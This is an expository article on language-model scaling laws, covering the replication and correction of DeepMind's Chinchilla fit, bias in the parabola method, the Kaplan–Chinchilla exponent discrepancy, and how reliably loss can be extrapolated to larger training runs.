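Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs and excluded five, which had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets. They then fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs, using the Huber loss and the grid of starting values that Hoffmann and colleagues had described.

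The table compares the results. The last two columns follow from the formulas above and Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP. The middle row uses more precise values of DeepMind's parameters, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source files.

| Estimate | E | A | B | α | β | β/(α + β) | Best size for Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.452 | 32 billion | 93 |
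| Hoffmann and colleagues, more precise | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.457 | 41 billion | 58 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 | 72 billion | 18 |

With the new parameters, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.3 trillion tokens, which nearly matches the Chinchilla model DeepMind built. DeepMind's parameters imply a much smaller model with several times as many tokens per parameter. The new exponent is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. It is compatible with the 0.50 and 0.49 from the other two methods, but the 0.457 from DeepMind's parameters is about three standard errors lower.

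The new estimates of A, B and α do not differ clearly from DeepMind's, but those of the irreducible loss E and the data exponent β do. The differences in E and β partly offset each other, and E + B/D^β is nearly the same under both fits for small training sets but diverges at the sizes relevant to large models. For 10 billion training tokens, it is 2.27 under DeepMind's more precise parameters and 2.28 under the new ones. The corresponding values are 1.83 and 1.89 for 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.77 and 1.85 for 10 trillion.

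The corrected law also predicts a smaller gain from more data. Giving Chinchilla unlimited text would lower its loss by 0.14 under DeepMind's parameters but by only 0.075 under the new ones. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues listed work that had already used the old values, which comprised a study of how to balance training costs against running costs, a calculation of carbon footprints, a widely read blog post about running out of text, and several of Epoch AI's own analyses. These projects needed the direct fit because it predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data, while the other two methods find only the compute-optimal combination.

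### An interval that was too narrow

The published uncertainty suggested a problem with the fit, even without new data. For the direct fit, Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, only 0.001 wide. That interval excludes 0.457, the value calculated from their own more precise exponents.

An 80% interval normally extends 1.28 standard errors to each side of the estimate. The refit's standard error is 0.018, so the width of its interval is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018, or about 0.046. Besiroglu and colleagues rounded this to 0.05, which is 50 times the width of DeepMind's interval.

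Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations:

standard error ∝ 1/√n.

To make an interval 50 times narrower, researchers need 2,500 (50²) times as many runs. Starting from 240 runs, that is 600,000, or about 510,000 if the factor is 46 instead of 50. Hoffmann and colleagues reported over 400 models and probably had fewer than 500.

Two more innocent explanations do not account for the narrow intervals. The paper states that the direct fit used only final losses, which rules out the hundreds of thousands of data points that the DeepMind researchers could have had from loss readings taken throughout training. Such readings would not be independent in any case. The paper's bootstrap, which drew 80% of the data 100 times, can also make intervals too narrow, but if each draw was without replacement, they would be about half their proper width. The reported intervals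 were about a fiftieth of that width.

### The optimiser and the rounding

In the first version of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out that DeepMind had plotted its data incorrectly. In the revised version, they attribute the discrepancy between the data and DeepMind's published fit to an optimiser that stopped too early and to the rounding of the published parameters.

An optimiser is a program that adjusts a set of parameters step by step to improve them, and stops when further steps improve them too little. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors at DeepMind, confirmed on Twitter that his team's optimiser had stopped before it reached the best fit. He and his co-authors said this fault caused all the problems that Besiroglu and colleagues had found.

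The Chinchilla formula makes it easy for an optimiser to stop too early. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an example with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155. Around the best fit, the total error curved about 350 billion times more sharply in the steepest direction, mostly a change in the exponents, than in the flattest, mostly a change in A or B. An optimiser can therefore meet its stopping rule once the exponents have nearly settled, while A and B are still far from their best values (B rose fivefold in the replication).

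Early stopping can also explain the narrow interval. If the optimiser halts near the same place on every resampled dataset, the bootstrap estimates will barely differ, however noisy the data are. Besiroglu and colleagues ran their optimiser to completion on each of 4,000 resampled datasets.

Rounding in DeepMind's printed parameters caused most of the poor fit first reported. In the original comparison, which used those parameters, the new curve had a smaller error for 90% of the runs, and a likelihood ratio test rejected DeepMind's parameters with a p-value below 10^(−135). Token counts are so large that the third decimal of an exponent matters. For 100 billion tokens, D^0.285 is 13% larger than D^0.28, which lowers the data term from 0.34 to 0.30. That change is several times the precision of the recovered losses. DeepMind's more precise parameters fit much better than the printed ones,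 though still significantly worse than the new estimates.

The extreme p-value therefore mainly reflected rounding. The case against the original fit depends more on its disagreement with the paper's other two methods, its impossibly narrow confidence interval and Borgeaud's confirmation. Outsiders could show that something was wrong using a published figure and standard statistics, but only the DeepMind researchers could check what their optimiser had done.

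### Checks on the replication

Derek Jones extracted the points again, directly from the PDF, for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a post on his blog Shape of Code. His training budgets matched those of Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10%. The size axis has no tick marks, so Jones and Besiroglu's group both had to infer its scale from other features of the figure. Jones used a dashed line at 40 billion parameters and concluded that Besiroglu's group had misplaced some of the labels.

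When Jones contacted them, Besiroglu replied that the line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. Jones then checked the figure's other panel, where it was at 39.554 billion, and noted that this small difference was enough to cause the 10% gap. The line is 39.24 units from the 100 billion mark. If it is at exactly 40 billion, a factor of ten covers 39.24/log₁₀(100/40), or 98.6 units. If it is at 39.554 billion, a factor of ten covers 97.4 units, the spacing that Besiroglu and colleagues had used, so the supposed error came from treating the 40 billion label as exact.

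Jones's calculation still showed that an error of this size would have mattered little. When he refitted the law with his own model sizes, A rose from 514 to 549, while α and β stayed at 0.35 and 0.37.

The five excluded runs have more influence on the fit. In an appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit with all 245 runs and reported that their main conclusions held, but β rose from 0.366 to 0.452 and the standard error of B grew to about five times B itself. The appendix again gives a as 0.512, although the exponents printed beside it imply 0.567. There are good reasons to exclude the five runs, since nobody would choose to train models of that size on so little data.

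Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, questioned a different input, the reported model sizes. They used a standard formula to calculate each model's size from the dimensions listed in the DeepMind paper. The results differed from the reported sizes for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A slightly different formula matched 44 of the 50. They refitted the law with each of the three sets of sizes, and none of the law's five parameters changed significantly. The compute-optimal ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per model parameter.

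A constant percentage error in size cannot change the exponent. If every recorded size N′ is c times the true size N, then

A/N^α = A·c^α/N′^α

so the fit compensates by multiplying A by c^α and leaves α alone. Adding the same number of parameters to every model is more harmful, because it changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones. Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, and α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Their study used the fitting code of Besiroglu and colleagues, so it tests whether the result is sensitive to model sizes but is not an independent replication.

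Even with correct data and a working optimiser, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is uncertain for large compute budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit compatible with ratios from 4 to 40 for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Twenty is a reasonable value within that range, but the data do not show that it is the best one.

### Bias in the parabola method

The parabola method seemed sound after the replication because it agreed with the corrected direct fit. It is also the most widely used of the three methods. Czech and colleagues report that researchers at companies including Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have applied it. They tested the method on noiseless losses generated from known Chinchilla laws. It recovered the right answer almost perfectly when α and β were equal and the model sizes were centred on the true optimum, but it gave the wrong number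 of tokens when the exponents differed, even by as little as in DeepMind's published law.

The error arises because the valley is not a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N_opt, so that w is zero at the best size. With the budget fixed, the law becomes

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

where P and Q are the size and data terms at the optimum and αP = βQ. Expanding the exponentials in powers of w gives

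L ≈ L_min + (k/2)·[w² + (β − α)·w³/3 + …], with k = αP(α + β).

The first term in the brackets is a parabola with its lowest point in the right place. The cubic term makes one side of the valley steeper than the other, and it vanishes only if α equals β. Fitting a parabola by least squares to many evenly spaced points between w = −h and w = h moves the lowest point to about

w = (α − β)·h²/10.

With DeepMind's printed exponents, α − β is 0.06. If the models range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, h is ln 16, or 2.77, and the shift is 0.046, so the method recommends a model nearly 5% too large. In the simulation by Czech and colleagues, which had only 15 sizes per budget, the recommended number of tokens was 5.1% too low. For models ranging from half to twice the best size, it was 0.3% too low.

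The formula contains two of the three sources of error that Czech and colleagues identify: the asymmetry of the valley and the width of the range of sizes. Neither depends on the budget, so the error multiplies every estimated optimum by the same factor. This moves the line through the optima up or down without changing its slope, so the fit gives the right exponent a but the wrong recommended size.

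The remaining source of error is off-centre sampling. Researchers do not know the best model size in advance, so they may train too many models on one side of it. If they miss the centre by the same factor at every budget, the line again only moves up or down, but if the factor changes with the budget, the line also tilts and the error grows with extrapolation. A narrow range of sizes worsens this problem because fewer runs lie near the true optimum, while a wide range increases the error from asymmetry. Published plots from DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek show signs of off-centre sampling.

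The size of the bias depends mainly on how unequal the exponents α and β are. Czech and colleagues fitted parabolas to budgets of up to 10^21 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^24. For a hypothetical law whose α was three times its β, the predicted number of tokens was up to 23% too low with perfect centring and up to 35% too high when the centre drifted. For DeepMind's law, the error with perfect centring was at most 5.1%.

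Czech and colleagues recommend the direct fit, with a change that removes the difficulty behind the failure at DeepMind. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three exactly, and the program has to search only over α and β. In their example, this reduces the ratio between the sharpest and flattest curvature from 350 billion to about 11. Even when the parabola method is unbiased, its exponent estimates had about eight times the variance of those from the direct fit, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs for the same precision.

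The direct fit also has a weakness, which is that it assumes the Chinchilla formula is correct. Czech and colleagues assume this throughout, including in the simulations in which the direct fit is unbiased. The parabola method assumes only that each valley is nearly symmetric around its lowest point. If the real loss follows some other formula, both methods can be wrong, and these simulations cannot show which would be closer.

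### What the bias would cost for Llama 3

To estimate the effect in practice, Czech and colleagues extracted the data points from a plot in Meta's paper on Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Their parabola fit reproduced Meta's published exponent for data, 0.537. At the largest model's training compute, it gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit to the same points, and therefore a smaller optimal model.

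They estimated how much computing this difference wasted by finding the smallest budget that could reach the same loss if divided in the best way. It was 6.5% below the actual budget. Assuming Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per hour each, with half their capacity in use, they valued the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million, or about 2% to 13% of the budget.

The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure, which implies a total cost of about $21 million. That total looks low. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At half that rate, the run would take about 21 million chip-hours and cost $43 million, and 6.5% of that is $2.8 million.

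Wasting 6.5% of the budget is worth avoiding, since a better fit costs almost nothing, but it would hardly affect the resulting model's performance. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, cutting a budget of this size by 6.5% raises the loss by about 0.001. The increase is small because, for a fixed budget, the loss changes little near the optimal number of tokens, even when that number is off by 60%. The error also leads to a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users would recover some of the money.

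The 6.5% waste seems to come mostly from which runs went into the fit, with little due to the parabola itself. When Czech and colleagues simulated a Llama 3 experiment with a narrow range of sizes and a drifting centre, the waste was only 0.2%, or $39,000, because the law they fitted to Llama 3 has nearly equal exponents. When they removed off-centre points and budgets without a clear valley from the real data, the two methods almost agreed and nearly all the waste disappeared.

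Applying the method to DeepMind's own data and extrapolating to Chinchilla's budget showed much more waste, 37.9% before cleaning the data and 12.5% after. Both figures treat a direct fit to the uncleaned data as the truth, which is risky because five runs in that dataset can move the exponent *a* from 0.513 to 0.567.

The exponents often differ more for models that handle sound or images as well as text. Simulations based on two published scaling laws for such models, with the same sampling flaws as the Llama 3 simulation, gave losses of 8.0% and 10.1% of the budget.

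## Why two laboratories found different scaling laws

DeepMind's three methods, once corrected, all give an exponent a of about 0.5, meaning that the best model size grows roughly as the square root of the compute budget. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found a value of 0.73, which leaves an exponent of only 0.27 for data.

At about 10^19 FLOP, both laws give an optimal model size of around 300 million parameters. At Gopher's compute budget, OpenAI's law gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion training tokens, while DeepMind's training-curve method gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. The OpenAI figures assume small batches, which use the least compute. With the larger batches that Kaplan and colleagues considered a good compromise between speed and compute use, they become roughly 485 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

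*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures such a difference by the smallest compute budget that could reach the same loss, as Czech and colleagues did for Llama 3. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, a compute-optimal model would match the losses from OpenAI's two splits of Gopher's compute between parameters and data with about 15% and 30% of that compute. Developers never followed OpenAI's law that far (Gopher itself had 280 billion parameters), so they wasted less compute than these figures imply.

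### The accepted explanation

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many steps, and the learning rate sets how large each step is. Researchers usually raise it from zero at the start (warm-up) and then lower it gradually (decay). Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their models, with 3,000 steps of warm-up followed by a decay to zero at step 250,000. Each step used 524,288 tokens, so the full schedule covered 131 billion tokens.

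Hoffmann and colleagues blamed this schedule. A loss recorded early in a long run, while the learning rate is still high, is worse than the same model would reach if the decay ended at that point. OpenAI's data therefore made short training look less effective than it is, and Hoffmann's group argued that this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They showed that a badly matched decay raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size. The explanation spread anyway, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the gap to early, non-converged training runs.

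### Removing the causes one at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), a group led from Tel Aviv University, tested the explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing OpenAI's result and then correcting its method step by step. They analysed over 900 training runs on models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They estimated the exponent from the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets, much as in DeepMind's parabola method.

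They first had to recreate an exponent higher than 0.73, because OpenAI's headline figure already includes a correction. OpenAI's measurements at a fixed batch size give 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues knew that these batches were too large for small models, so they estimated how much compute smaller batches would have needed, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages.

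| Experiment | Exponent a | 95% interval | Best tokens per parameter | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 | 9 to 232 | 800 billion |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 | 7 to 50 | 300 billion |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 | 10 to 39 | 190 billion |
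| Optimiser tuned to each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 | 14 to 16 | Within 15% of Chinchilla's |

The first four sizes are rough calculations from the exponents and the token ratios. In the top row, the ratio of tokens to parameters at the middle budget of 5.7×10^17 FLOP is about 111, the geometric mean of 8 and 1,536. The best model at that budget has √(C/(6 × 111)), or 29 million, parameters. Chinchilla's budget is about a million times larger, so the best size grows by a factor of a million to the power 0.835, or about 100,000, to 3 trillion parameters. Changing the exponent by just 0.02 changes the size by about a third over such a long extrapolation. The same arithmetic gives 78 billion for the bottom row, which fits the 15% that Porian and colleagues report.

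The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This takes a large multiplication at every position in the text. OpenAI left that multiplication out of its compute count, perhaps because its models used the same table for the last layer and for the embeddings, which convert incoming tokens into numbers by a look-up that takes little compute. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embeddings from model size because models of different depths then fell on a single line. The last layer held 94% of the parameters that Porian and colleagues counted in their smallest model and 8% in their largest. Leaving it out therefore greatly understated the compute that small models used, and at small compute budgets the best choice appeared to be a tiny model trained on a great deal of text.

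OpenAI's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. A model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, so its training would end long before the learning rate reached its full value. Small models had to train on more tokens than would otherwise be best to get past the warm-up. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters. The exact length matters little. For a model with 108 million parameters, the loss stayed between 3.53 and 3.55 with warm-ups from 0.25 to 8 times that length.

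The remaining cause was the optimiser's settings, mainly the batch size, the amount of text used for each step. With OpenAI's batches, the 5-million-parameter model would take only about 200 steps. Porian and colleagues ran a separate search over learning rates and batch sizes, and settled on batches of 20 text sequences for the smallest model and 640 for the largest. Because small batches give noisier signals, they also had to adjust β₂, which controls how long the optimiser averages over past steps. OpenAI had lowered the learning rate for larger models, but Kaplan and colleagues warned that they had not tried higher rates for runs that stopped early.

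These faults all changed the exponent because they hurt small models most. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, and the estimated best model size is 2.1 times too small at the lowest of the 12 budgets but correct at the highest. The budgets span a factor of 2,048, and 2,048^0.1 is 2.1, so a power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.6. That power law gives a model size 2.7 times too large at Chinchilla's budget, which is 23,000 times the highest one measured.

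Learning-rate decay had little effect on the exponent for the best model size. At these budgets it was never best to train on more than 10 billion tokens, and by that point OpenAI's schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so its runs had in effect used a constant rate. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final experiment reached 0.497 without decay. Decay does lower the loss considerably, including in larger runs, so Hoffmann and colleagues were right to use it.

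The order in which the three faults are corrected barely affects their measured contributions. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser and left the other two faults in place, the exponent was 0.717. Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.12 if it comes first and by 0.11 if it comes last. The 0.717 is also close to OpenAI's 0.73, which suggests that the batch-size correction Kaplan and colleagues used worked about as they intended.

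The developer DeepSeek had suggested that different training texts might explain part of the gap. Porian and colleagues repeated every step on OpenWebText2, a dataset similar to OpenAI's, and the exponents never differed by more than 0.03.

One weakness is that they tuned the settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour Chinchilla's answer. They estimated from their own data that ideal tuning at every ratio of tokens to parameters would move the exponent by less than 0.032, and away from OpenAI's. The predicted model size is less certain than the exponent, because including the compute for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, raises the prediction at Chinchilla's budget by about 16 billion parameters.

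### Deriving the gap from the Chinchilla formula

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly by algebra. They took the Chinchilla formula as true and calculated the exponent OpenAI would have measured by leaving out embeddings and studying small models.

The embedding table grows in proportion to a model's width. The other parameters grow with the square of the width times the number of layers, and so with the cube of the width if depth keeps pace. If N is the number of parameters without embeddings, the total is therefore

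N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

and the dimensions of DeepMind's models give ω ≈ 47,500. Embeddings make up half of the total when N is about 10 million. With the full count in the size term and OpenAI's count in the budget, the loss is

L = E + A/(N + ω·N^(1/3))^α + B·(6N/C)^β.

For very small models the total is nearly ω·N^(1/3), so the size term shrinks only as N^(−α/3). Minimizing the loss then gives the exponent

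a = β/(α/3 + β)

instead of the usual β/(α + β). With the refitted constants, these are 0.76 and 0.51. The exponent does not fall smoothly from one to the other. According to the formula of Pearce and Song, it first climbs to 0.98 at around 2 million parameters, then drops to 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at a billion.

When embedding parameters are left out of the count, the relation between compute budget and best model size is not a power law, so the exponent of a power law fitted to it depends on which models the experimenter trains. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models covering OpenAI's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's.

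They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. The context length was only 16 tokens, so the experiment is more a check on the algebra than a realistic test of training.

The same approach explains another disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the lowest achievable loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.057. The refitted Chinchilla law gives an exponent of 0.178 for the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum. When Pearce and Song fitted OpenAI's curve, which has no irreducible loss, to their simulated small models, they got 0.069, which is closer to OpenAI's figure. The curve fitted well in that range, which may be why OpenAI chose it. Pearce and Song recommend that researchers count all parameters and include an irreducible loss.

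### Where the two accounts differ

Both groups confirm an exponent near 0.5 and agree that the way OpenAI counted parameters and compute was a major cause of the discrepancy. They also agree about the effect of the learning rate. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, the exponent was 0.58 when every model used the same learning rate and 0.49 when each used its best rate. Also matching the learning-rate decay to each training length left it at 0.49.

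Pearce and Song attribute essentially the whole gap between the exponents 0.50 and 0.73 to counting, together with small scale. Porian and colleagues attribute less of it to counting. In their experiments, counting the last layer lowered the exponent by 0.13, and the warm-up accounted for another 0.10. If counting alone produced an exponent of 0.74 or more, there would be no gap left for the warm-up to account for.

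The range of model sizes may explain some of this. The smallest model of Porian and colleagues had 330,000 parameters by OpenAI's count, compared with 790 for the smallest in the simulation, and the parameters left out of that count matter most in tiny models. The simulation also assumes that a formula fitted to models with at least 70 million parameters still holds at 790. The training runs are therefore better evidence of the size of each effect. Pearce and Song claim only to have found the main cause, and they list warm-up among several differences that they expected to be minor.

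### Later work on training settings

Later researchers have fitted scaling laws to training settings such as batch size and learning rate. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the best batch size grows with the amount of data to the power 0.46 and with model size to the power 0.145. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, the best batch size therefore grows with model size to the power 0.61. This roughly agrees with the batch sizes that Porian and colleagues chose, which grow with an exponent of about 0.67. The best learning rate depends mainly on model size. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model held out of the fit, the predictions were off by an average of 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size.

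Scaling laws for learning rate and batch size may not transfer well between developers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large model, warns that the fitted law depends strongly on the text used to measure the loss and on the formula chosen. The report's law predicted a learning rate 1.6 times that predicted by another developer's law, even after a rough adjustment for their different schedules.

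The formula for the loss is also still in dispute. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's separate terms for size and data but raises their sum to a fitted power, as OpenAI's formula did. The algebra for the best split stays the same, but the fitted constants change. At the largest current budgets, the two formulas recommend ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100. Careful tuning can remove the bias that Porian and colleagues found, but not the uncertainty about which formula to extrapolate.

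### What OpenAI's published points could show

A statistician who had only OpenAI's budgets and best model sizes could have refitted the line and seen that it conflicted with DeepMind's, but could not have told which line was wrong. When Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's method, the biased line had an R² of 0.999 and a narrow interval, while the corrected line had an R² of 0.997. Resampling the points measures their scatter, and a fault that affects every small model in much the same way adds hardly any scatter.

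Plotting the lowest loss against compute would not have revealed the errors in OpenAI's method, because they nearly cancelled. The long warm-up and large batches made the losses of small models too high, while leaving the last layer out of the count made their compute too low. The resulting curve almost coincides with the fully corrected one.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out a conflict between their own scaling laws. The amount of data they recommended grows so slowly with compute that their compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than their data law allows. The two curves meet at around 8.6×10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and the laws must fail at or before that point. Gopher's compute budget was two thirds of that figure. Readers of the 2020 paper could therefore have seen that its advice was doubtful at the scale where DeepMind later tested it, though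 they could not have seen why.

To find a cause, a critic had to look at how OpenAI had counted parameters and trained its models. Pearce and Song identified the missing embeddings using only the two published papers, but they needed the descriptions of the methods, DeepMind's formula, and an understanding of how the embeddings' share of parameters changes with model size. The warm-up problem is visible in one of OpenAI's own plots, where the best number of training steps for many compute budgets is close to 3,000 or below it, but readers can recognize the problem only if they know that the learning rate is still rising during those steps.

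DeepMind's researchers knew a lot about training and still emphasized learning-rate decay, so expertise alone was not enough to rank the possible causes. Porian and colleagues had to train new models to measure each effect, using a total of 3×10^21 FLOP, about half a percent of the compute DeepMind used for Gopher.

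## Predicting beyond the range of a scaling law

AI labs fit scaling laws to small training runs to predict the results of large ones. These predictions can fail because the curve does not hold beyond the range of the runs it was fitted to, or because a lower loss does not lead to success on the tasks developers care about.

Readers often cannot check either point from the published work. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 45 fitted a numerical law, but only 28 described how. Nineteen papers came with analysis code, and 17 with measured scores or trained models. Most papers that gave the number of runs behind each law had fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 teams trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far beyond the data researchers can trust a law, and most teams reported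 no meaningful validation.

### How the fitting choices change the answer

Li and colleagues then fitted scaling laws themselves, changing one choice at a time. They used their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the 245 runs that Besiroglu's group had recovered from DeepMind's figure, and Porian and colleagues' runs. For each variant they calculated the best model size at the compute budgets of Chinchilla and of Llama 3's largest model. The table gives the smallest and largest sizes, rounded to one digit.

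| Choice varied | Runs fitted | Best size at Chinchilla's budget | Best size at Llama 3's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | DeepMind | 40–100 billion | 300 billion–1 trillion |
| Measure of error to minimize | DeepMind | 100–200 billion | 1–3 trillion |
| Which runs to include | DeepMind | 30–300 billion | 200 billion–3 trillion |
| Which runs to include | Porian and colleagues | 400 million–50 billion | 1–400 billion |
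| Optimiser | Porian and colleagues | 1–30 billion | 3–200 billion |
| Formula or method | Li and colleagues | 60 billion–3 trillion | 500 billion–100 trillion |
| How to set the learning rate | Li and colleagues | 50 billion–3 trillion | 400 billion–100 trillion |

A researcher who tries to confirm a published scaling law by starting the fit from its constants may simply get those constants back. When the optimiser began from DeepMind's published constants, it ended at almost the same ones, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit.

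Some failures were obvious. With one optimiser, the fit to DeepMind's runs gave an optimal model of 4×10^21 parameters trained on 30 tokens. With OpenAI's formula, the best amount of training data came out as one data point, whatever else Li and colleagues changed. People are more likely to be misled when one optimiser gives 1 billion parameters and another gives 30 billion, because neither answer looks absurd.

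The ranges overstate the uncertainty of a careful analysis because they include choices few analysts would defend, such as dropping every model above 100 million parameters. The widest ranges come from Li and colleagues' own runs, which used only one training length each at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, so the fit had little data for large models.

The consequences of choosing the wrong model size also vary. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the best size for Chinchilla's compute budget is 72 billion parameters. A developer with that budget would waste about 11% of the compute by choosing 40 billion parameters, about 4% by choosing 100 billion, and about half by choosing 300 billion.

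### How the irreducible loss changes a forecast

For models that split their compute in the best way, the Chinchilla law reduces to

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is again the irreducible loss, while A and α now describe how the rest falls with compute C. An error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If α is off by 0.01, a thousandfold extrapolation changes the predicted loss above E by about 7%. Having to estimate E as well adds further uncertainty, because a change in E can offset changes in A and α within the measured range.

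Suppose a laboratory measures the loss at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. One analyst fits 1.6 + 1.2·x^(−0.15) and another fits 1.8 + 1.005·x^(−0.195), where x is the compute in FLOP divided by 10^19.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss if E = 1.6 | Loss if E = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.800 | 2.805 |
| 10^20 | 2.450 | 2.441 |
| 10^21 | 2.201 | 2.209 |
| 10^24 | 1.813 | 1.906 |

Between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, the curves differ by less than 0.01, so a handful of slightly noisy runs could not be used to tell them apart. At 10^24 FLOP, they differ by 0.09. That is a large gap in terms of compute, because the first curve reaches a loss of 1.906 with an eleventh of the 10^24 FLOP that the second requires.

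The two best-known scaling laws also nearly agree at lower compute but diverge at higher compute. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* puts OpenAI's law, which has no irreducible loss, and DeepMind's on a common scale. Using the paper's formulas, the predicted losses differ by at most 0.04 between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI's law gives 1.66 and DeepMind's gives 1.91. OpenAI's prediction is then below 1.69, DeepMind's estimate of the irreducible loss.

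Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much the estimate of E, the irreducible loss, varies by chance. They fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data but gave very different estimates of E. E can be measured only once the loss starts to level off, which it had not done in models this small.

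This uncertainty can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models that rescale their internal numbers before each layer's main computation (pre-norm) with models that do so after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they gave each design its own irreducible loss, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm did better at larger sizes, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared one value. They favoured pre-norm, partly because they trusted the curves most near the data and partly because post-norm was harder to tune.

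Their small runs did predict the loss of a model about eight times larger than any in the fit, provided they tuned the training settings thoroughly. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore affects the small end of the curve most, as Porian and colleagues had found with OpenAI's batch sizes and warm-up.

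### Forecasts tested on larger runs

The best evidence that loss can be predicted far outside the fitted range comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Its researchers published a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in their Delphi series before training it. That model had 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the run.

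This was a demanding test. An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2 is 0.004, whereas the two invented curves above differ by 0.08 at 300 times the largest fitted budget, so a forecast this accurate could have told them apart. The researchers also published the forecast in advance, so they could not choose the formula after seeing the result or leave a failure unreported. Their fits for a later stage of training, described in *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, include an irreducible loss because a straight line on logarithmic axes predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

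Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as a loss of 2.252 and reports that the run finished below it. A lower loss is better, but the gap is still a forecasting error, and its size matters when testing the scaling law.

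Scaling laws can also extrapolate outside language modeling. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle-physics data, fitted a law to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, none above 3×10^18 FLOP. For each combination, the researchers tried several learning rates and random starts and kept the best result. The law predicted the losses of five later runs with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum error of 0.66%.

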